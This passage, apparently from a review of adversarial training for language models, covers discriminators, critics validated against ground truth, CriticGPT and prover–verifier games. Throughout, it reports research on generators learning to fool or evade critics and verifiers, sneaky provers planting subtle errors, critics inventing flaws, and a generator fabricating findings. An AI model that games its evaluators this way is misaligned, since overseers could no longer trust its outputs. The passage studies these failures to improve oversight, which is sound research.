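Both the student and the discriminator need a warm-up before they are trained against each other. When Chi and colleagues skipped the student's warm-up for their 7-billion-parameter student, its score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, probably because the discriminator could too easily tell the student's outputs from the teacher's. When they skipped the discriminator's warm-up instead, the score fell to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from imitation alone. The student had already learned to imitate the teacher, and an untrained discriminator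 provided little useful feedback beyond that.

Damani and colleagues train the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps and then use three devices to keep the contest useful:

- The discriminator trains only on generated answers that passed the validator. Otherwise it could do well by spotting broken answers, which the validator already catches.
- A replay buffer stores earlier answers. Half of the generated examples in each discriminator update are recent, and half are a random sample from the whole of training so far. This makes it harder for the generator to bring back an old trick that the discriminator has forgotten, like the image generator that alternates between cats and dogs.
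- Updates to the discriminator pause while its accuracy on the latest answers is above 80%, which gives the generator time to catch up.

They report that these measures reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it.

Bou and colleagues use a similar pause, with a limit on how many updates the discriminator can miss in a row. In their hardest experiment, they added a replay buffer and scored answers with a slowly changing average of the discriminator's recent versions. The generator's success still rose and fell repeatedly, as the generator found features that fooled the discriminator and the discriminator then learned to recognise them.

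Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, trained a single 3-billion-parameter model, SGALM, as both generator and discriminator, so one can't be paused without the other. As the generator, it reads four real examples, such as school maths problems with their solutions, and writes another. As the discriminator, it labels an example "Real" or "Fake", and the probability of "Real" is the score.

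Before training, the discriminator gave real and generated examples nearly the same average score, about 0.99. After one round, real examples averaged above 0.9 and generated ones below 0.2. It gave equally high scores to real examples it had never seen, so it hadn't simply memorised the ones it was trained on. Wu and colleagues looked for the patterns that distinguished the generated examples but couldn't find them.

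The generated examples still differed in their scores, though, so Wu and colleagues standardised the rewards within each batch, much as in the example with scores of 0.01 and 0.05. The generator kept improving. The model's accuracy on school maths rose from 68.0% to 72.7%, while plain imitation of the same data reached 68.6%. It also gained about 5 points on science questions and 3 on programming problems. Two separate models gave similar results at about twice the training cost, so sharing weights mainly saves money.

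It is less clear how large the discriminator should be. In GAD, a larger one didn't help. Giving the 3-billion student a 7-billion discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8, and giving the 7-billion student a 14-billion one changed it from 50.8 to 50.5. Bou and colleagues found the opposite on tasks with exact answers. They withheld the validator during training and used it only to measure the results:

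| Source of the reward | Multiplying four-digit numbers | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Small discriminator | 86.1% (0.6 billion parameters) | 71.8% (1.7 billion) |
| Large discriminator | 94.9% (4 billion) | 87.8% (32 billion) |
| Validator | 93.8% | 85.8% |

One possible explanation is that Bou and colleagues paused a discriminator that got too far ahead, while Chi and colleagues updated theirs on every batch. The tasks also differ, since a larger model helps more when the reference answers follow an exact rule than when they are ordinary chat. No experiment has separated these explanations.

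*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), an independent researcher's paper on generating reasoning in the style of a given model family, also reports a failed attempt to use a critic smaller than the generator. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had learned shortcuts. It could still tell real reasoning from generated reasoning on examples it hadn't seen, but it gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator. This is weak evidence, because the paper gives no measurements of the failure and nobody has replicated it. The problem is plausible, though, because a discriminator that relies on one superficial cue can be accurate and still give the generator no useful direction. Li and colleagues' contest over deception also worked with a weaker critic, but it had a separate judge to correct that critic.

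### Resemblance and truth

A discriminator rewards the generator for writing text that looks like the references. Whether this also makes the text correct depends on how easily a wrong answer can pass for a reference. In multiplication, the references are correct products with no style to copy, so the generator can match them only by getting the product right. Plain imitation of the same answers reached only 0.5% accuracy on new problems, so adversarial training taught the generator something that imitation didn't. But plain imitation did better on another of Bou and colleagues' tasks, working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure. It reached 94.5%, while training with the best discriminator reached 81.6%.

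When Damani and colleagues removed the tests from the bug-fixing task and rewarded the generator only for resemblance, it learned to make small edits like a person's, but its fixes didn't work any more often. The small size of the edit is visible in every human fix, but seeing that the fix is correct requires working through the program. Rewarding resemblance alone on Countdown-Code also did little to increase the share of problems solved. Bou and colleagues later did as well on that task with a discriminator as with a validator, but their discriminator was about ten times larger than Damani and colleagues' and they trained for 4,000 steps instead of just over a hundred. A discriminator can therefore go beyond surface features and learn to judge correctness on some tasks, but a developer couldn't tell whether it had done so without a validator.

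Bou and colleagues also trained a generator to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone. Judges with biomedical training saw each generated abstract beside a real one and mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time. They made this mistake 44% of the time with the same generator before training, and between 21% and 37% of the time with three leading commercial models. As training continued, the abstracts increasingly included preliminary findings that motivated the proposed work. The generator had been given no findings, so it must have made them up. Real abstracts report such findings, and the discriminator could not check whether an experiment had taken place. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both models, which would at least let the discriminator compare the abstract with them.

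Mistakes in the references cause a related problem. If GPT-5-Chat repeats a common misconception, a student that repeats it resembles the teacher more closely than one that corrects it. Zhang and colleagues warn that plain imitation can teach a student to copy the teacher's confidence even when the student doesn't know the answer. They expected adversarial training to reduce this risk, since the student never sees the teacher's answers. But the discriminator does see them, and if they are all confident, a student that admits it doesn't know will resemble the teacher less.

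Resemblance to the references is useful for safety when the references show the behaviour people want and the generator's misbehaviour looks different, as with the doctored tests. It doesn't protect against behaviour that never appears in training, because the discriminator scores only the answers it receives. In VARL and in Bou and colleagues' method, the discriminator also doesn't read the generator's reasoning, so it gives identical answers the same score even if one was produced for a bad reason. Nor does the score help a person investigate an answer. For example, a grant reviewer who learns that an abstract has a 0.9 probability of being real still doesn't know which of its findings to check.

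## Critics that must point to a flaw that can be checked

A validator can check a flaw that a critic names, unlike a discriminator's score. *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), the method in the averaging-function example, uses the validator's verdict to decide which side wins the point. Its experiments cover biographies and computer programs.

### Why one complaint can stand for every requirement

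A program is correct only if it does the right thing on every input, and a biography is accurate only if every claim in it is true. Write R(c) = 1 if an output meets requirement c and R(c) = 0 if it doesn't. The output is right when the product

R(c₁) × R(c₂) × R(c₃) × …

equals 1, and a single failure makes the product 0. The smallest of these numbers behaves in the same way, because it is 1 if every requirement holds and 0 if any of them fails. Therefore

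product of all R(c) = minimum of all R(c)

Computing the product means checking every requirement, and a program can have endlessly many possible inputs. Showing that the minimum is 0 takes only one input on which the program fails. The critic searches for that input, so the contest becomes

maximise over generators, minimise over critics: average of R(the requirement that the critic picks)

This has the same solution as the original problem only if the critic finds a failed requirement whenever one exists. Suppose a program meets 99 of its 100 requirements. It is wrong, so the product is 0. A critic that picks requirements at random picks the failed one once in 100 tries on average, so the generator's average reward is 0.99 and fixing the program would add little. A critic that always picks the failed requirement brings the reward down to 0.

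The minimum is also the same however many requirements fail, so a biography with one false claim gets 0, just like a biography with twelve. Before training, the larger generator in *RLAC* made about twelve false claims in eight sentences, so a perfect critic would have failed almost every biography and left the generator almost no successes to learn from. A less skilled critic is more likely to miss when there are fewer errors to find, so better biographies pass more often and the generator can learn from them.

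### One round of training

For biographies, a round of training works like this:

1. The generator writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic makes four complaints about each biography. Each complaint gives a reason, a sentence number and the claim that the critic thinks is false.
3. The validator first checks that the claim really appears in that sentence, so the critic can't invent an error and attribute it to the biography. It then uses part of FactScore, an existing fact-checking tool, to compare the claim with Wikipedia.
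4. A biography passes if the validator upholds none of the complaints. The generator trains on pairs of one biography that passed and one that failed.
5. The critic trains on pairs of complaints about the same biography, one that the validator upheld and one that it rejected.

Both models learn through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. The loss for each pair is

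−log σ(β × [log(new/old probability of the better output) − log(new/old probability of the worse output)])

where σ turns the gap into a number between 0 and 1, and β scales it. At the start of a round, the new and old probabilities are equal, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better output and halves that of the worse one, then with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. The updated models become the "old" models for the next round.

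For programs, the generator writes eight solutions to each problem, and the critic proposes two test inputs for each solution. The validator compares the program's output with that of a reference solution, which neither model sees.

In one task, the generator had to write a function that enlarges a drawing canvas and leaves the new area blank. Its code returned a completely blank canvas, which erased the drawing. Before training, the critic tested the function on an empty canvas, where this bug doesn't show. After training, it proposed enlarging a filled canvas from two by two pixels to three by three, which exposes the bug.

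The training problems came without reference solutions, so the researchers had the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept those that passed the problems' own tests. Even a validator that runs code can therefore depend on a model's judgement. A reference solution may pass the usual tests but mishandle the unusual inputs that a critic looks for, and the critic is then rewarded for faulting correct programs. Using GPT-4o to write the reference solutions hardly changed the final average score (56.5 instead of 56.6), so the result probably doesn't depend on errors peculiar to one model family.

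### When the contest teaches nothing

Suppose the generator writes one flawed output and one sound output. The flawed one loses with probability r and the sound one loses with probability e. The pair teaches the right lesson if only the flawed output loses, which has probability r(1 − e). It teaches the wrong lesson if only the sound output loses, which has probability e(1 − r). Otherwise the two outputs get the same result and there is nothing to compare. The right lessons outnumber the wrong ones by

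r(1 − e) − e(1 − r) = r − e

This is also the difference between the two outputs' average rewards, 1 − e and 1 − r. If a critic wins against every output, flawed or sound, this difference is zero and the critic is useless.

The values of r and e depend on both the critic and the validator. Let q be the probability that the critic names a real flaw when there is one. Let t be the probability that the validator upholds a real flaw, and f the probability that it upholds a false complaint. Every complaint about a sound output is false, so e = f. For a flawed output, r = qt + (1 − q)f. Subtracting one from the other gives

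r − e = q × (t − f)

| | q | t | f | r | e | r − e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good critic, good validator | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Good critic, validator that upholds too much | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Weak critic, good validator | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Blind critic, perfect validator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect critic, validator that tosses a coin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

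Because the two factors multiply, perfecting the other component can't make up for a blind critic or a random validator. A weak critic still helps a little. In the third row, about 13 of every 100 pairs train the generator in the right direction and 4 in the wrong one, so it can improve, but slowly.

*RLAC* includes an experiment that matches the last row. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, training slightly lowered the share of true claims in the generator's biographies, from 61.9% to 60.7%.

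### Results on biographies

The researchers took 170 people from a collection of Wikipedia biographies, trained on 120 of them and tested on the other 50. The generator and the critic began as copies of the same model, Qwen3 with either 4 or 8 billion parameters. One alternative method, FactTune-FS, checks every claim in every biography. Another uses ArmoRM, a frozen reward model that gives each biography a score without looking anything up. The final measure was FactScore, the share of a biography's claims that Wikipedia supports. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies with the 8-billion model:

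| Method | True claims | False claims | FactScore | Validator calls in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Frozen reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The clearest advantage is the 5.7-fold reduction in validator calls. Checking four complaints about each of 1,200 biographies takes 4,800 calls per round, while checking all of the roughly 30 claims in each biography would take about 36,000. For four-sentence biographies, which contain about 17 claims, the reduction was 4.4-fold. These counts exclude the compute needed to train and run the critic.

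RLAC's advantage in accuracy is less certain. Compared with checking every claim, it removed about 0.8 more false claims per biography but also lost about 0.8 true ones. *RLAC* reports repeated training runs only for the 4-billion-parameter model. In those runs, RLAC averaged 0.831 and exhaustive checking averaged 0.793, each with a standard deviation of about 0.016. The gap of 0.022 for the 8-billion model is not much larger than that. On a similar test with medical conditions instead of people, the 4-billion model scored 0.955 with RLAC and 0.945 with exhaustive checking, and RLAC used 6.8 times fewer calls.

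One possible reason checking less could work better is that exhaustive checking counts some statements several times. For example, from a sentence about the Hong Kong performer Aaron Kwok, the tool may extract the claims that he is a singer, that he is a Hong Kong singer and that he is a renowned Hong Kong singer. That statement then has three times the weight of one that yields a single claim. No experiment isolates this effect.

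FactScore is used both to check the critic's complaints in training and to grade the final test. If it wrongly accepts some kind of claim, training can push the generator towards making such claims, and the test will count them as true even though its subjects are new.

Since the two models started out identical, the experiment shows that a critic can help a generator of equal ability. It doesn't test whether a weaker critic could also help.

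### Results on programs

For programs, the comparison methods were reinforcement learning with a fixed set of tests for each problem and reinforcement learning with a frozen reward model. They trained on about 22,000 problems, and RLAC trained on 2,000 of these. The scores are averages over nine measures from standard coding benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
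|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Frozen reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Fixed tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC beat the fixed tests by less than one point for both models, and it did worse on some measures. It also ran 192,000 tests during training instead of 7.86 million, but running a test takes little compute, so this matters less than the saving on biographies. More importantly, a critic can write a new test for each program, so it can catch bugs that a fixed list might never find.

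### Frozen and adapting critics

With a frozen critic, the generator learned to write less, unlike the student whose answers grew to 1,300 tokens under a frozen discriminator. Before training on biographies, the 4-billion-parameter model made 19.6 true claims and 12.1 false ones per biography. After training, it made 17.8 true and 3.8 false with the frozen critic, and 21.6 true and 4.8 false with an adapting critic. The frozen critic therefore produced the higher FactScore, 0.825 against 0.817, even though the resulting biographies contained less information.

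A critic in this contest can object only to claims that appear in the biography, so the generator can leave out a doubtful claim as safely as correct it, and it isn't penalized for leaving out true ones. FactScore also misses omissions, because it measures how much of what the generator wrote is true, not how much it should have written. *RLAC* treats the frozen critic's higher score as superficial. That is reasonable if readers want full biographies, but a reader who mainly wants to avoid errors might prefer the shorter ones.

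The frozen critic's success rate is better evidence that the generator had learned to evade it. Late in training, about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic challenged were true, compared with about 60% for the adapting critic. On programs, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, and its tests became minor variations of earlier ones. The adapting critic's share stayed above 39%, even though its generator ended up writing better programs, which left fewer bugs to find.

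Letting the critic adapt had a small effect on the finished programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the generator solved 92.1% after training with the frozen critic and 93.3% after training with the adapting one, a difference of two problems.

### Checking steps of reasoning against a known answer

Many maths problems come with a correct final answer but no verdict on the steps that lead to it. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* uses the answer as an indirect check on a critic that judges the steps. The critic reads the generator's reasoning in slices of about 320 tokens and approves or rejects each slice. The generator's reward is

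(1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + share of slices approved

Because the two rewards are added, a wrong answer with every slice approved earns 1, the same as a correct answer with every slice rejected. The critic's accuracy therefore matters a lot. Damani and colleagues had found that adding two rewards let an answer with a doctored test keep its point for passing.

The critic earns one reward for distinguishing the generator's reasoning slices from reference reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, as in a GAN. It earns another when its judgments of the slices match whether the final answer is correct. If the answer is wrong and the critic approved eight of ten slices, only two judgments match, so the agreement is 0.2.

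This check is much coarser than looking up a single claim. If a ten-slice solution fails because of one mistake in the seventh slice, the critic gets the highest agreement by rejecting all ten, including the sound slices before the mistake. If two errors cancel out and the answer is right, the critic gets the highest agreement by approving both errors. Nothing tests whether the critic's written comments identify the real error.

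The method still improved results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. The generator had 7 billion parameters and the critic only 1.5 billion:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Final answers only | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| Final answers and a frozen critic | 58.6% | 42.0% |
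| Co-trained critic, agreement reward only | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| Co-trained critic, resemblance reward only | 60.2% | 43.3% |
| Co-trained critic, both rewards | 61.3% | 44.3% |

The critic helped about as much as one could hope from a noisy signal, and co-training it helped more than keeping it frozen. But resemblance to the reference reasoning contributed slightly more to the gain than agreement with the known answers, so the gain doesn't come mainly from checking the critic.

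Slice length also affected accuracy on the 2024 exam, which was 57.4% with slices of 160 tokens and 56.8% with slices of 1,440. Very short slices often contain no clear error and very long ones usually contain at least one, so in both cases the critic has few contrasts to learn from.

In another experiment, the generator stopped after three slices and learned only from the critic's scores. It reached 57.7% on the 2024 exam after 6 hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours of training on final answers. The paper suggests using this method for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to check. However, a solution that stops early gives the critic no final answer to agree with, so this version relies mostly on resemblance. The exam also had known answers that could confirm the generator had improved, which a new proof would not have.

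### Planting errors to train the critic

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) reverses the purpose of the contest by training the generator to improve the critic rather than to solve problems. A process reward model is a critic that scores each step of a solution. Training one normally requires many labelled mistakes, and labelling them by hand is slow and expensive. In this method, the generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to turn it into a wrong step that the critic will accept.

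| The altered step is | The critic calls it | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Penalizing the generator for a step that is still correct stops it from fooling the critic by changing nothing important. It also means that both players lose when the critic rejects such a step, so their rewards don't always add up to the same total and this isn't a minimax game.

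An automatic procedure checks whether the altered step is wrong by comparing it with the original. It requires the new step to be similar but not identical, and looks for differences in the algebra, numbers, units and conditions of any theorem used. This is easier than judging an arbitrary solution, because the procedure has the correct step to compare against. But the method works only where somebody has already written out the correct steps.

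The generator's errors became subtler during training. In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll. The chance of rolling a 2 on the second roll is 2/6 if the first number was odd, which happens a third of the time, and 1/6 if it was even. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it worked out both chances correctly but took their plain average, 1/4, instead of weighting them by how likely each case was, which gives 2/9.

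Juneja and colleagues then used the trained 8-billion-parameter critic to guide other models as they solved problems step by step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier process reward model across four solvers and five maths benchmarks. But the individual scores in their results table give an average gain of only about 2.3 points, and some of the printed averages don't match the scores beside them.

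The critic also worked as a reward for training Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on 500 maths problems was 76.8% before training, 80.0% after training on final answers, 83.0% with the earlier process reward model and 86.8% with the adversarially trained one. A critic can therefore help a somewhat larger generator, at least when the critic's training included a reliable source of labelled mistakes.

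The critic's remaining errors suggest a limit to this approach. It caught a solver that divided by zero while reaching the answer the problem setter may have expected. But it accepted a proof that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate with every term, and another that used Jensen's inequality outside the range where it holds. Juneja and colleagues think the generator rarely managed to plant errors of this kind. If so, the critic misses them partly because the generator produces a limited range of mistakes. Consistent with this, making the generator larger improved the results more than making the critic larger did.

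### Where no check exists

All three methods need some source of ground truth during training. *RLAC* needs a validator that can decide whether each complaint is correct, *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* needs known answers and examples of good reasoning, and Juneja and colleagues need complete worked solutions. After training, the generator or critic can work on problems without these, but developers then have to trust that what it learned carries over to those problems.

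The need to check flaws against known facts also limits which flaws the critic can learn to find. Wikipedia can be used to check where a well-known person was born, but it may have nothing on an obscure one. A biography can also give a misleading impression of someone's life even if every claim in it is true, and checking those claims against Wikipedia won't reveal this.

If the validator can't recognise a flaw, it is no more likely to confirm a correct complaint about it than a false one. In the formula, t then equals f, so r − e is 0 however skilled the critic is. The critic also gains nothing by raising such flaws, so training will steer it towards complaints that the validator can confirm. A generator may then become very good at avoiding wrong dates while still writing misleading biographies.

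*RLAC* suggests extending the method to stories and scientific writing, but its experiments don't cover them. A critic might object that a story's ending is unconvincing or that a study's conclusion goes beyond its data. Tests and reference works can't settle most of these objections, so a person or another model has to judge them.

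## Critics whose complaints are weighed by a person or a weaker model

When a judge rather than a validator rules on complaints, the critic's reward depends on what the judge believes. A validator that runs a program can keep f, the chance of upholding a false complaint, near zero, but a judge who is rushed or can't follow the output may have a high f without anyone noticing.

Suppose the judge upholds 90% of complaints about real flaws and 30% of complaints about invented ones, and the critic earns a point for each complaint upheld. When an output has no flaws the critic can find, it earns nothing for reporting none and 0.3 points on average for inventing one, so training rewards inventing flaws. If developers also subtract a point for each rejected complaint, an invented flaw earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, and the critic scores better by reporting nothing. But training also rewards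 the critic for making false complaints more convincing, and once the judge accepts more than half of them, inventing a flaw again earns more than reporting none.

Trivial complaints are harder to discourage because they are often true. If the critic objects that a function's name isn't very descriptive, the judge may well agree, but then also has to decide whether the complaint matters.

### Producing, recognising and explaining an error

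OpenAI's early work on critics, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, mostly avoided these incentives. Its critics learned by copying critiques that people had written, and earned no reward for convincing anyone. The generator summarised one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example, the narrator talked about Steve, the main character of Minecraft. The generator said the story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

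Readers reported about 50% more flaws with the critic's help, but the extra ones could have been false complaints that they believed. To check this, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. The summary writers also judged the readers' other complaints. They considered 71% valid when the reader had help and 73% when the reader didn't, so the extra complaints were about as sound as the rest. Many of the extra complaints were minor, though, and when two people compared critiques, they agreed on which was more helpful only about three quarters of the time.

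The same work asks how much of what a model can detect it can also explain. It compares three abilities:

- **Generation (G):** how good the model's answers are on average.
- **Discrimination (D):** how good the chosen answer is when the model writes two and picks the one that it scores as less likely to be flawed.
- **Critique (C):** how good the chosen answer is when the model writes two and criticises both, and a person picks the one with the less serious valid criticism.

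Suppose a model gets 60% of problems right. If it writes two independent answers to each problem, at least one is right 84% of the time, so no method of choosing between them can do better than that. Suppose also that choosing by the model's own scores gives a right answer 75% of the time, and choosing with the help of its critiques gives one 70% of the time. The gap between generation and discrimination is then 15 points, and the gap between generation and critique is 10. The remaining 5 points, the gap between critique and discrimination, represent errors that the model can recognise but doesn't explain well enough for a person to act on.

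This last gap matters most for oversight, because a model that recognises a flaw but can't point it out gives the judge only a score. On summaries, discrimination beat critique by about the same margin at every model size, although larger models wrote more helpful critiques. Discrimination also did better on a logic puzzle, but critique did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension.

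The gap is hard to interpret, however. Discrimination can look better than it is because a discriminator may recognise a careless writer's style without seeing any particular error. A critic can also raise a complaint it has little confidence in and let the person reject it, which inflates the results for critique. McAleese and colleagues later trained discriminators to detect whether a program contained a planted bug. Among the 10% of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, their critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. They concluded that a discriminator's score is a poor measure of what a model knows.

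### CriticGPT

CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 critic for code, added reinforcement learning to this arrangement, which rewarded the critic for writing critiques its judges liked. The main safeguard was to give the judges something they already knew to be true, so they could check the critiques against it.

To produce training data for CriticGPT, contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described it as if they had found it in a review. They ran an existing critic on the altered code and were asked to make the bug hard enough that the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked four critiques of the code, three written by models and one made from their own description of the bug. They also rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed anything serious, or contained a nitpick or an invented problem. A reward model learned to predict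 their overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to score well with it.

The inserted bug gives contractors a known error to check for, so they can easily tell whether a critique mentions it. Raters agreed about this more often than about whether a critique was complete or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, according to automated ratings by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors disagreed too much about those critiques for their ratings to train a good reward model. For complaints about anything other than the inserted bug, the critic's reward still depends on what the contractor believes.

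One test program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT found this security hole. It also warned that opening files only for reading "ignores potential use-cases needing write", and it overstated how serious its other complaints were. A user who acted on all of them would have spent much of the time on minor issues.

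#### How often people preferred its critiques

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to other contractors' in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. On code with inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The code with inserted bugs resembles CriticGPT's training data, so the results on naturally occurring errors are a better guide to ordinary use. But a person had already caught each of those natural errors, so the sample leaves out errors that people tend to miss.

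The judges came from the same pool of contractors as the human critics, but nobody rated their own work. They didn't know who had written each critique, and they could see a description of the known bug. This makes the comparison reasonably fair, but it measures which critique contractors liked better, and a contractor who can't recognise an invented bug won't mark the critique down for it.

Training the critic for the task helped a lot. McAleese and colleagues estimate that an ordinary ChatGPT-style model would need about 30 times as much computation in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to catch inserted bugs at the same rate as the trained critic.

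They also tried the critic on answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so in 6% of cases. Part of the difference may come from selection, because the first figure covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem. Some raters may also have believed a false complaint.

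#### Invented bugs and human–model teams

CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but still far more than people did. Invented bugs waste time, and OpenAI reported that its human trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing them. A generator trained on those labels would learn to avoid things that were never wrong.

People can filter out some of these complaints. In one experiment, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit or delete each comment. They often deleted comments but rarely added any. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques by people working alone. Other contractors preferred the edited critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time, which is no better than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone, so people helped mainly by removing false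 complaints.

#### Trading recall for fewer false complaints

Because longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones, McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets developers choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic:

1. The procedure makes the critic begin by quoting a piece of the code, so that it has to comment on something specific. It does this four times.
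2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these in four ways, again starting with a quotation. The procedure keeps the best two of the eight results and repeats this step twice more.
4. From all 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

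If a critique with two complaints scores 1.5 and one with five scores 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 per complaint puts the short critique ahead, 1.7 to 1.4, while a bonus of 0.3 puts the long one ahead, 2.4 to 2.1. In the experiments, critiques averaged two to five complaints, depending on the bonus. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT achieved a better combination of completeness and accuracy than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

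The search selects critiques that the reward model predicts contractors would rate highly, so it can't correct a mistaken belief that most contractors share. McAleese and colleagues don't know which point on the trade-off is best for training a generator. Finding out would require training separate generators with critics at different settings, which they considered too expensive. For the same reason, they didn't test whether a generator trained with the critic's help writes better code.

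#### A test with known answers

One experiment did measure whether critiques helped people judge correctly. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed the problem's tests, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic of GPT-4's size made no significant difference to their accuracy.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. They had to sample the generator many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems, while the critic got one attempt at each solution and no search. The later CriticGPT might have done better. Still, the result deserves more weight than its place in an appendix suggests. In the other experiments, people judged the critiques, so a critique could do well by being convincing. This experiment tested whether critiques led people to the right answer, and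 found that they did not.

In 2024 OpenAI said it was beginning to build such critics into its work with human raters. Its 2025 code reviewer, described by Maja Trębacz and colleagues, serves programmers instead and puts more weight on avoiding false complaints. Other researchers have tried to make the judge's task easier or to change what the judge rewards.

### Writing solutions that a weak judge can check

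Developers can train the generator to write answers whose flaws are easy to see, instead of training a critic to explain the flaws. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed the prover–verifier game for this in 2021 and tried it on small yes-or-no problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied it to language models at OpenAI. The generator is called the prover, and a smaller model, the verifier, judges whether its solutions are correct.

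The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. As the helpful prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Unlike in a debate between two models, the verifier sees only one solution at a time. The contest aims at two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
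- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold in an equilibrium of the game where the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover gives its best response. The proof assumes a prover that could produce any output, so it is only a guide for real models.

#### One round of the game

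The experiment used school maths problems with known answers, and the prover and verifier trained on separate halves of them. In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the untrained prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. These included the sneaky prover's attempts to fool earlier verifiers. The prover then trained against the new verifier. Both models restarted from their original state in every round, and only the collection of solutions carried over.

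For each problem, the prover writes several solutions in one role, and training subtracts the average verifier score from each. Suppose four solutions from the helpful prover end up at 3, 2, −2 and −3, and only the second is wrong:

| Solution | Score above average | Helpful prover's reward | Reward if the sneaky prover had written it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Wrong | 2 | −2 | 2 |
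| Correct | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The last two solutions are correct but lose a point because the verifier finds them less convincing than average. The helpful prover therefore can't score well by writing correct solutions that the verifier can't follow.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first and convincingness second, but it worked less well. They think the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognise mistakes.

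Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. Early solutions often contained several obvious errors, while a later one had sound steps but started from an equation that misstated the problem. Such solutions could help train critics, much like the bugs that contractors inserted for CriticGPT.

The size of the verifier mattered. The contest went similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pre-training computation. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were again hard to follow. One possible reason is that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles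 it. But Kirchner and colleagues didn't tune the training separately for each size, so better settings might have fixed both problems.

#### The effect on people

The contractors in this experiment didn't take part in the training. They had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, and researchers compared their decisions with the known answers. This is better evidence than which critique people prefer, because a wrong solution that convinces the contractors counts against the method.

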